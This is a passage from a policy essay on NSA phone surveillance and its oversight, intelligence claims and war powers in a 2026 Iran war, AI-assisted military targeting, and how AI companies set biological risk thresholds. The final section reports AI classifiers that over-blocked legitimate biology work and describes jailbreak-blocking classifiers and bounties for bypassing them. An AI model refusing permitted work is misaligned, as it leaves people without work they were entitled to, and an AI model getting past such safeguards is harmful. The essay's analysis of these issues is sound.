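3. Nobody knows in advance which records those are, and analysts can trace the connections only if they have all the records in one place.
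4. The whole collection is therefore relevant, even though almost no single record in it is.

Government lawyers added that courts let grand juries demand large files that contain only a few useful documents. But a grand jury asks for the files of a particular person or firm over a particular period. If a record counts as relevant because including it makes a search tool work better, the relevance requirement excludes no records.

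The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying inside the United States, accepted the argument in May 2006 after hearing only from the government. The judge who signed the first order wrote no opinion explaining why the law allowed it, and the court did not issue a full explanation until August 2013, after the program had become public. Judges renewed the order about every ninety days, and at least 15 had accepted the legal theory by early 2014, according to the news article *NSA's phone data collection program is illegal, says government watchdog*. The phone companies could have objected, but none did in those years.

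The court allowed analysts to start a search only from a number that one of 22 designated NSA officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records daily against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the system of safeguards had "never functioned effectively".

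Even a search that followed the rules could cover many phone numbers, because analysts could look at a suspect's contacts, those people's contacts, and one step further. If each number has 75 contacts, one search covers 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. In 2012 the NSA searched from roughly 300 numbers, which would cover more than 120 million on the same assumption, ignoring overlap.

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Members could read a classified description of the program but could not discuss it with voters, and many never saw it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the program, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly". Wyden could not contradict him without revealing classified information. Three months later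 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

### Fifty-four plots

Officials defended the surveillance by citing its results. In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that it had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events, and soon afterward he gave the number as 54. The evidence was classified, so the public could not check the number.

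The count of 54 cases covered both the phone records program and the NSA's use of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to read the messages of foreigners abroad. Most of the cases relied on the Section 702 program. Only 13 had any connection to the United States, and some involved sending money or other support to terrorist groups rather than plotting attacks. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, pressed Alexander on these points in October 2013, and Alexander conceded them. By then other politicians had been repeating for months that the NSA had stopped 54 attacks.

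That December, two federal judges considered the claim. Richard Leon noted that the government had not cited a single case in which the bulk records stopped an imminent attack, and he ruled the program probably unconstitutional. Eleven days later, in New York, William Pauley wrote that the program's effectiveness could not be "seriously disputed", relying on the government's own sworn descriptions of three cases. His ruling is an example of judicial deference, in which a court accepts the government's judgment on security without making its own assessment.

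### What the oversight board found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was in a better position than either judge. Congress created the five-seat board on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, and its members can read classified files. Thirteen senators asked it to examine the NSA programs and report publicly, and it published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* in January 2014.

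The board's members received classified briefings from the agencies and questioned officials about individual cases. Twelve of the 54 cases involved Section 215. For each of the twelve, the board asked what the phone records had contributed and whether investigators already had that information or could have obtained it another way. In the best-known case, a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, the first lead came from an email the NSA had read under Section 702. The phone records then supplied a new number for one of the conspirators, but the FBI already knew who he was.

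The board could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference in a counterterrorism investigation. It also found no case in which the program had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. The records had mostly added detail to cases the FBI was already working on, or reassured investigators that a foreign plot had no U.S. connection.

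The one partial exception was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted in 2013 of sending about $8,500 to al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack. The phone records led the FBI to him in 2007, but the FBI had already investigated him in 2003 and closed the case. The board thought the FBI might well have found him again without the NSA. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction but found that the classified record contradicted the impression officials had given of how important the program was in his case.

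The government also argued that the program would have caught one of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who phoned a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board answered that the NSA already knew the Yemen number, so the government could have asked phone companies for calls to that number alone.

One reason to trust the board's skepticism is that it used much the same method to assess surveillance under Section 702 and reached the opposite conclusion. In July 2014 it reported that this surveillance had first revealed unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases.

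By a vote of three to two, the board also found the phone program illegal, for four reasons:

- the records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them;
- "relevant" could not stretch to cover all of them;
- Section 215 did not allow standing orders for new records every day;
- the law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

The government argued that Congress approved the court's reading of the law when it renewed the law. The board replied that accepting this argument would undermine the public's ability "to know what the law is" and to hold representatives accountable for it (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

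### The case for the program as insurance

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, who had both served in Bush's Justice Department, dissented from the legal conclusion and the recommendation to end the program. Brand argued that a preventive tool can be worth having even if it has not yet been key to stopping an attack. Both thought it was valuable in a crisis to quickly confirm or rule out an American connection.

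They had a point about the evidence. If the program stopped, on average, one attack a decade that nothing else would have stopped, the chance of seeing no such success in seven years would still be about 50%, so the record could not rule out that rate. It does make greater usefulness unlikely. If the program stopped one such attack every two years, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be about 3%.

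But the insurance argument is weak if a narrower program would give the same protection. The board found that orders for the records of particular suspects would have produced the same results in the cases it studied. Press reports in February 2014 also said that the NSA was collecting less than 30% of Americans' call records, mainly because it was missing most mobile calls. A search that misses most calls gives little assurance that a plotter has no American contacts.

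### The end of the program

Obama had tightened the rules on searches six days before the report came out, but he left the collection running while Congress considered a replacement. A year later, the board listed its main recommendation, to end the program, as "Not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015).

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York overturned Pauley's ruling. It called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" and held that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The court did not decide the constitutional question, and it did not order the NSA to stop because Section 215 was about to expire. Congress let the section lapse for a day, then passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2. The surveillance court allowed bulk collection to continue during a six-month transition, and the collection ended in late November 2015.

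Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a particular suspect. Even so, orders on 11 targets produced more than 430 million records in 2018. The NSA shut down this smaller program in 2019 after discovering that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. PCLOB found in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Section 215 expired in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it.

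### How the powers drifted

The broader readings of both laws began with words that Congress had chosen as limits. Congress struck the pre-emption clause from the war authorization and added "relevant" to Section 215, but left the executive branch to apply both. Broad wording is reasonable right after an attack, when nobody knows who else is involved, but lawyers return to the same wording years later for purposes Congress had not considered.

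Secret interpretation mattered more for the phone records program than for the war authorization. Nobody who stood to lose from the government's reading of "relevant" took part when the court adopted it. That reading lasted seven years in secret, and an appeals court rejected it less than two years after it became public. The idea that the war authorization covers "associated forces" was largely public, yet it survived. A phone customer could show legal standing by pointing to a leaked order that covered his own records, but almost nobody has standing to challenge a war.

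A law with an expiry date lapses unless Congress renews it. The 2001 authorization has none, so to end it Congress must pass a repeal and either get the president's signature or override a veto. Section 215 had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it routinely until the leak, because members heard much the same claims each time and could not test them. Congress did let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Surveillance did not stop at once, because existing court orders remain in force until they expire, reportedly in March 2027. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

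Nobody had the job of testing whether the phone program worked. The surveillance court checked whether the government was following its rules, and the congressional committees heard the NSA's own claims of success. In 2009 Judge Walton asked the government to show how the program's value justified collecting so many records. Officials replied with sworn statements, and the court restored the NSA's full access that September. The oversight board could have checked those statements, but it had no confirmed members between 2008 and 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office just before Snowden's leaks.

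### The board since 2025

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democrats. With one seat already vacant, that left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Two of the Democrats sued, and Judge Walton ruled the removals illegal in May. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his warning that a presidential power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". In July an appeals court suspended his order, reasoning that Congress must explicitly limit the president's removal power and had not done so here. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the two members' lawyer had argued their case before a panel of that court.

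The staff have kept working under rules that the full board adopted in 2024. In April 2026, with Section 702 about to expire, they published a report praising it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the reaction from civil liberties groups, one of which called it "a BethCLOB report". A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, took the report seriously in *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), citing 98.5% FBI compliance with the newest rules and a continuing fall in searches for Americans' information, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. But Nextgov gives the 2024 figure as 5,518, so searches rose by about a third in 2025.

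PCLOB's staff do not always side with the agencies. A later report, listed on the board's *Events and Press* page, concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigor and does little to guide how the bureau allocates resources. But the 2014 report carried weight partly because members of both parties had read the same files and published their disagreements. The board has only one member left, so outsiders who doubt a staff report have no dissenting opinion to consult.

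## The 2026 strikes on Iran

President Trump began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026, citing only his constitutional powers. Presidents who ordered attacks under the 2001 authorization had usually cited both it and those powers. US and Israeli forces attacked together while Oman, the mediator between Washington and Tehran, still thought a deal was possible. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and hit more than 1,000 targets in two days. The United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, in support of an earlier Israeli campaign.

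### "Imminent" in public and in private

Officials described the threat differently to different audiences in the first three days. AP's *US intel did not suggest a preemptive strike from Iran* and a Reuters report cover the first three statements below. The White House (2026) made the fourth in its report to Congress.

| Date | Audience | How officials described the threat |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | The public, in a video by Trump | "imminent threats from the Iranian regime" |
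| February 28 | Reporters, from unnamed senior officials | Signs that Iran might strike US forces first |
| March 1 | Staff of congressional committees, in private | No intelligence that Iran planned to strike first, but a danger from its missiles and proxy forces |
| March 2 | Congress, in writing | A threat that had become "untenable"; the word "imminent" does not appear |

The people who described the private briefing insisted on anonymity, and their accounts differ on whether officials called the threat imminent. Two of AP's three sources heard officials describe a general threat in the region from missiles and proxies, the armed groups that Iran supports. The third heard them emphasize an imminent threat from both to US personnel and allies. Reuters' two sources also remembered the word "imminent". Some of these people may have talked to both agencies, so outsiders cannot tell how many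 different people gave these accounts.

The third account does not support the claim about an Iranian first strike, because AP's sources agreed that officials had no intelligence of one. It does suggest that officials were using "imminent" to mean that Iran could attack at short notice, a danger its missiles had posed for years. Most people who watched Trump's video probably took the word to mean that an attack was about to happen.

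Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, testified to Congress in March about the agencies' annual threat assessment. According to Defense One (2026), she said it was not the agencies' job to determine "what is and is not an imminent threat". Whether a threat is imminent is partly a legal and political judgment, but agencies routinely estimate how likely an attack is and how soon it might come, and she could have given that estimate without using the word. A commentary in Asia Times took her evasion under oath as a sign that the White House had interpreted the intelligence differently or dismissed it.

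### Missiles that could reach America

Trump also argued that Iran would soon be able to hit the United States with a ballistic missile. He presented no evidence, and people familiar with the intelligence told Reuters that intelligence reports did not support his claim.

Outsiders could check this claim against a published estimate. In May 2025, while the administration was promoting its Golden Dome missile shield, the Defense Intelligence Agency released a chart of missile threats to the US homeland. The agency judged that Iran could use its space rockets to develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to, but did not say that Iran had made that decision. The agency was helping to make the case for a missile shield, so it had little reason to understate the danger.

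Reuters' sources said the newer reports did not support Trump's claim. Those reports should have supported it if Iran had made the decision or received foreign help in the nine months after the estimate. The White House report of March 2 gave protecting the homeland as a reason for the strikes but did not mention a missile that could reach it.

The nuclear claim was harder to check. Trump wrote that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons "despite the success" of the 2025 bombing. The International Atomic Energy Agency had tested US claims on the ground before the Iraq war, but it could neither confirm nor refute this claim because Iran had kept the agency's inspectors away from its bombed enrichment sites since June 2025.

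### Brian O'Neill's case against the decision

Before the Iraq war, analysts were wrong about the weapons, and politicians then overstated the analysts' findings. Brian O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that the analysts got Iran right and the president failed to use their work. He calls the problem "permission capture", in which a president with the power to act starts to feel entitled to use it, treats warnings as obstruction, and takes having made a decision as proof that it was a good one. O'Neill writes that when the agencies did not endorse the war, Trump found his endorsement elsewhere.

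Later reporting supports much of this. Political Wire's *The Warnings That Came Before the Iran War* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which senior aides and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that this was a rare opportunity to dismantle its nuclear program. According to the same account, Gabbard briefed Trump on the agencies' assessments. He seems to have heard and overruled her, so the former intelligence official who inferred in Defense One that she had no part in the decision was probably wrong.

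An enemy's weakness can be a good reason to attack now, but it is a reason for preventive war, which aims to stop a danger from growing. Officials had suggested this war was preemptive, meaning that it aimed to stop an imminent attack.

The warnings were mostly about what would happen after an attack. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the CIA reportedly judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei. US officials reportedly thought Israel's plans for toppling the regime were "detached from reality". Some of these judgments have held up. The regime survived, and by December a former Guards commander, Mohsen Rezaei, headed its national security council. The journalist John Dickerson also concludes in *He Alone Did it* that Trump received explicit warnings of many dangers that later arose.

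O'Neill's case is weaker on the threat itself. The prewar assessments are still classified, and what the public knows of them comes largely from people who have reason to distance themselves from an unpopular war. In 2002 the agencies also looked more careful than the politicians until investigators examined the files. O'Neill hedges accordingly, writing that intelligence "appears to have done its job".

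His proposals would make the question easier to settle next time. When a president uses force, Congress would receive the agencies' prior assessments, including confidence levels, gaps and dissents. The intelligence committees could then compare later claims of success with updated assessments. He also wants an analytic review board independent of the director of national intelligence, and protected channels for analysts who think someone has suppressed their work. He doesn't expect any of this to stop a determined president.

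### The administration's defense

The fullest defense of the strikes is the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), by its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. It was published on April 21, almost two months after the war began. The department sends most of its statements to the media but only posted this one on its website, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

Rubinstein argues that the war began before February, and that a country already in a lawful armed conflict need not show before each new operation that an attack is imminent. Iran and its proxies had carried out well over 100 attacks on US personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. In his view, these attacks created an armed conflict that the United States lawfully joined in June 2025, and the ceasefire that followed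 did not end it because all sides kept planning to fight. He does not argue that an Iranian attack was imminent, and he states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

This would make what the intelligence showed in February legally irrelevant. The government's own lawyer also did not support the reasons Trump gave the public in his video, and justified the war on different grounds.

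Rubinstein's other argument, which is stronger as policy, is that states build nuclear weapons in secret. A threatened country may therefore never get a clear warning, and its last chance to act may come before the weapon exists. The loss from a nuclear attack is so large that even a low probability could justify a drastic response. But this argument requires very little evidence. If officials treat secrecy as grounds for alarm, a lack of evidence can never reassure them. US officials reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons.

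Republicans in Congress also relied on precedent. On March 3, the Senate Republican leader's office (2026) pointed out that the opening days had involved no ground troops, and quoted John Kerry, a Democrat, saying in 2011 that presidents of both parties had used force without express authorization. The comparison was reasonable for a few days of bombing but became harder to defend as the war went on.

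### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to stop presidents from fighting long wars on their own authority. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and must then stop within 60 days unless Congress declares war or authorizes the use of force. According to Zengerle and Holland (2026), he can claim 30 more days if the troops' safety requires it. Trump reported on March 2, so his 60 days ran out on May 1.

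That day the White House sent Congress a letter in which Trump declared that the hostilities "have terminated", because a ceasefire had held since April 7. He added that the threat from Iran "remains significant" and that US forces were still adjusting their positions, with the details in a classified attachment. The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told a Senate hearing that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock. The Senate had just rejected a sixth attempt to halt the war (Jalonick, Groves and Kim, 2026, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*). Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican who voted for the attempt, called the deadline "not a suggestion".

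Senator Kelly's office (2026) published a reply that 38 Democratic senators sent on June 7. The senators pointed out that the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports with more than 15,000 troops and 20 warships, and that the Justice Department and the Supreme Court have treated a blockade as an act of war. In 1973 the House committee behind the War Powers Resolution wrote that "hostilities" included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. To counter Trump, the senators also quoted Rubinstein, who argued on April 21 that the 2025 ceasefire did not end the conflict because both sides were still preparing to fight. Ten days later Trump argued that the 2026 ceasefire did end hostilities, though both sides were again preparing to fight.

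Each definition let the president avoid a legal requirement, although a lawyer could argue that "armed conflict" in international law and "hostilities" in the 1973 law are different terms. He did not need a new justification for attacking if the old conflict had never ended, or a vote in Congress if the new hostilities had ended. The senators asked him to publish the Justice Department opinion behind his interpretation, because without it they could dispute his conclusion but not examine his reasoning.

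The law also lets Congress order a withdrawal through a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the House took one up in March. Congress passed such a resolution in June, according to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew-language report *הסנאט דחה ניסיון להגביל את סמכות טראמפ לתקוף באיראן*, but the White House ignored it as unconstitutional. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling against measures that bypass the veto gives that position some support. If the White House is right, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto and end the war, which it never approved.

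### The war after it "terminated"

On May 7, six days after Trump's letter, US aircraft struck the Iranian port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026). The two governments signed a memorandum in June and, after several days of strikes on each other, agreed on June 28 to halt the attacks (The Straits Times, *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks*, 2026).

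The halt had ended by July, when Trump notified Congress that "military action" had restarted the week before, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026). Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026) had reported in May that the administration planned to reset the 60-day clock if fighting resumed. Under that interpretation, a president can fight for up to 60 days, declare a ceasefire and then fight for up to 60 more. The second 60 days would have run out in September. The House voted that month to restrict further strikes, with seven Republicans in favor.

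The Senate rejected the measure 51 to 48 on November 19 (Weiss, *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes*, 2026). By then Republicans had lost both chambers in the midterm elections, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war. Trump said he had had "no choice". The Obama administration could argue that Congress had endorsed the war on Islamic State by funding it. But Congress has never passed a dedicated appropriation for the Iran war, and it never debated the $87.6 billion the White House requested in June (HeadTopics, *Trump retains authority to bomb Iran as Congress flips after midterm defeat*, 2026). The Pentagon has paid for the war with money it already had.

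The stated aims have shifted too. In February they included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and keeping it from getting nuclear weapons, and Trump urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The March 2 report added the broader aim that Iran cease "being a threat", which has no obvious end point. It also mentioned keeping commerce flowing through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Iran closed the strait in response to the attack, and reopening it became the main subject of negotiation.

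On December 4 Trump again defended the war as a way to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium, according to Tiền Phong's Vietnamese report *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. He has also said that the blockade is enough and he no longer needs a deal, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, has claimed that Iran is developing chemical weapons. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that he gave no details of where the program is or how far it has advanced, and Iran dismissed the claim as propaganda.

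### AI-supported targeting and the Minab school

The public knows even less about how the military chose its targets. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly used AI to suggest hundreds of targets in Iran, locate and rank them, and assess whether striking them would be legal. The main system is Maven, led by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, sensor data and other sources, and it includes Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which was by then in open dispute with the Pentagon. In 2024 Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly only about 60% of the time in good weather. That figure may not apply to the version used two years later, and it doesn't measure how often people caught the errors.

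One strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that outdated targeting data may have been the cause, while the Pentagon was still investigating. TechNode Global, which summarized that report, stresses that Reuters did not report that an AI system had chosen the school, and its summary does not link any AI system to the error. Outdated data could mislead a human analyst just as easily. AI could make such errors more common if it produces targets faster than people can check them, but this is a general concern rather than a finding about Minab.

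The Pentagon holds the targeting records, and it was investigating its own strike. Its inspector general and Congress's armed services committees can ask for such records. Reporters and human rights groups can establish that a building was a school, but not what the officer who approved the strike saw. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review weapons that select and fire on targets themselves, but it does not clearly cover software that only recommends targets to a person. The Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and closed most of its programs for protecting civilians, according to the Brennan Center.

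The center wants Congress to require both testing before and during use and reports on known failures. For a case like Minab, a reviewer would also need to know how old each piece of data was, which system displayed it, and how long the approving officer spent on it.

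## Biological risk thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI company that rates a model's danger is judging its own product, whereas the governments in the Iraq and Iran cases were judging an adversary's weapons. The company has motives to err in both directions. A low rating lets it sell the model with fewer restrictions, while a high rating advertises how powerful the model is.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

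In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. OpenAI's staff wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that they feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email, or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI published four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped this would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

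OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and gave this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. This finding could mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the delay worked. OpenAI had also gathered much of its evidence while only the weaker versions were public, so it could not show what people would have done with the strongest one if OpenAI had released it in February.

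Holding a model back also works only while the company controls it. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing access over unflattering results.

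### How a test result becomes a release decision

In 2019, OpenAI had no published standard for how dangerous a model had to be before the company would withhold it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, published one in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. These policies are voluntary, though several governments have since required companies to publish similar ones.

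Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Threat model.** The company describes who might cause what harm with a model. Anthropic worries in particular about people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a biological or chemical weapon.
2. **Capability threshold.** The company defines the ability that would make this harm plausible. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Above it is "Critical", which OpenAI first applied in September 2026, for hacking.
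3. **Evaluation.** Testers usually question a version of the model that does not refuse, because an attacker might get past the refusals. They compare its answers with those of human experts, and outside specialists look for abilities that the standard tests miss.
4. **Sign-off.** At Anthropic, staff experts draft the assessment and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether it is adequate.
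5. **Safeguards.** The company adds filters, monitoring, access controls and protection against theft. It can also withhold the model, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the sign-off after it happens. The company needs their approval only when its case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway. The public can read the threat model and the threshold in full, but sees only selected test results and almost none of the debate about them.

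### Acting on a danger the company cannot rule out

Anthropic's 2025 policy required added safeguards when tests showed that a model had crossed the threshold, and also when the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic first acted on the second condition in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any earlier model had carried. Anthropic said it did not yet know whether the model needed them.

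Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, but that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic had started preparing the AI Safety Level 3 protections earlier, for models it expected to need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

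The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic designed them to stop long, detailed help with a weapon, not to hide every dangerous fact. They especially target "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it limits how fast data can leave its computers, because a thief would need to move a very large file to steal the model.

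OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it High for biology, although the company did "not have definitive evidence" that it met the definition. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in the same words that August. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

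The rule makes sense because adding an unnecessary classifier does much less harm than leaving out a necessary one. A classifier uses some extra computing and blocks some legitimate questions, while a successful biological attack could kill a great many people, so even a small probability of harm is reason enough to add the classifier. The same probability might not justify stopping work on a model, which would mean giving up far more.

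Wrongly blocked questions can still be a considerable problem. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, then its top model, by about 85%. The company still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company's September 2026 announcement that it had stopped scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that the company could not always tell weapons research from vaccine research and chose to block without waiting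 for certainty. Anthropic said the scientists had hidden the purpose of their work, which gave it some grounds for suspicion. But in the case it described most fully, it did not name the scientist, the institution, the country, or the virus strain or other agent involved, so nobody else can judge whether it was right.

### A strong result or a weak test

A company that says "We cannot rule it out" may have run a good test and gotten an alarming result, or it may have run a test too poor to rule anything out. In the following example, with invented numbers, a company initially sees a 20% chance that its model is dangerous and can use either of two tests.

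| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that score high | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless models that score high | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of danger after a high score | 54% | 21% |
| Chance of danger after a low score | 1.5% | 11% |

Suppose the company considers a danger ruled out when its probability is below 5%. The strong test can rule out the danger, depending on the score, but the weak test cannot, whatever the score. If the company uses the weak test and announces that it cannot rule out the danger, outsiders learn only that the test was weak. Adding safeguards may be right in both cases, but outsiders who hear the same announcement cannot tell whether the probability of the danger is 54% or 11%.

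In the post announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It said the tests are also not good enough to support a strong argument that the risk is high, and called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The biological test results OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent were mixed. On a virology test, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, and all of them, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human expert. OpenAI had not rated GPT-4o High, so beating the experts on that test could not have decided the agent's rating. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.

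Outside specialists found more worrying evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Two of SecureBio's virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and thought it gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models. Seven other experts thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

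OpenAI also argued that its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and that enough small improvements, each minor on its own, would eventually bring a model to that level. This is a good reason not to wait for a dramatic result. It also means that the rating rested on a judgment about the trend, and readers of the system card could not find a score that triggered it.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. This was better evidence than a quiz, because it measured what people achieved with the model. But the groups were very small, and the participants only wrote plans. Anthropic decided that 2.5 was close enough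 to its threshold to act, but outsiders can't tell from that number whether the threshold was in the right place.

### The largest laboratory trial

A written plan does not show whether someone can do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do that work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

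Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction. Those judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
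| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

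After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit but fairly strong evidence against a very large one, at least for those people and those models. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the last step of a task that involved assembling DNA.

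The trial also points to some possible reasons why good test scores may not carry over to the laboratory. The models frequently gave incorrect answers on the DNA assembly task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot such mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. More practiced users might have done better.

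The trial cannot show what today's models can do. It started with models such as Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes in designing experiments and people are getting better at using AI. Anthropic complained about a laboratory trial it had supported, possibly the same one, because such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

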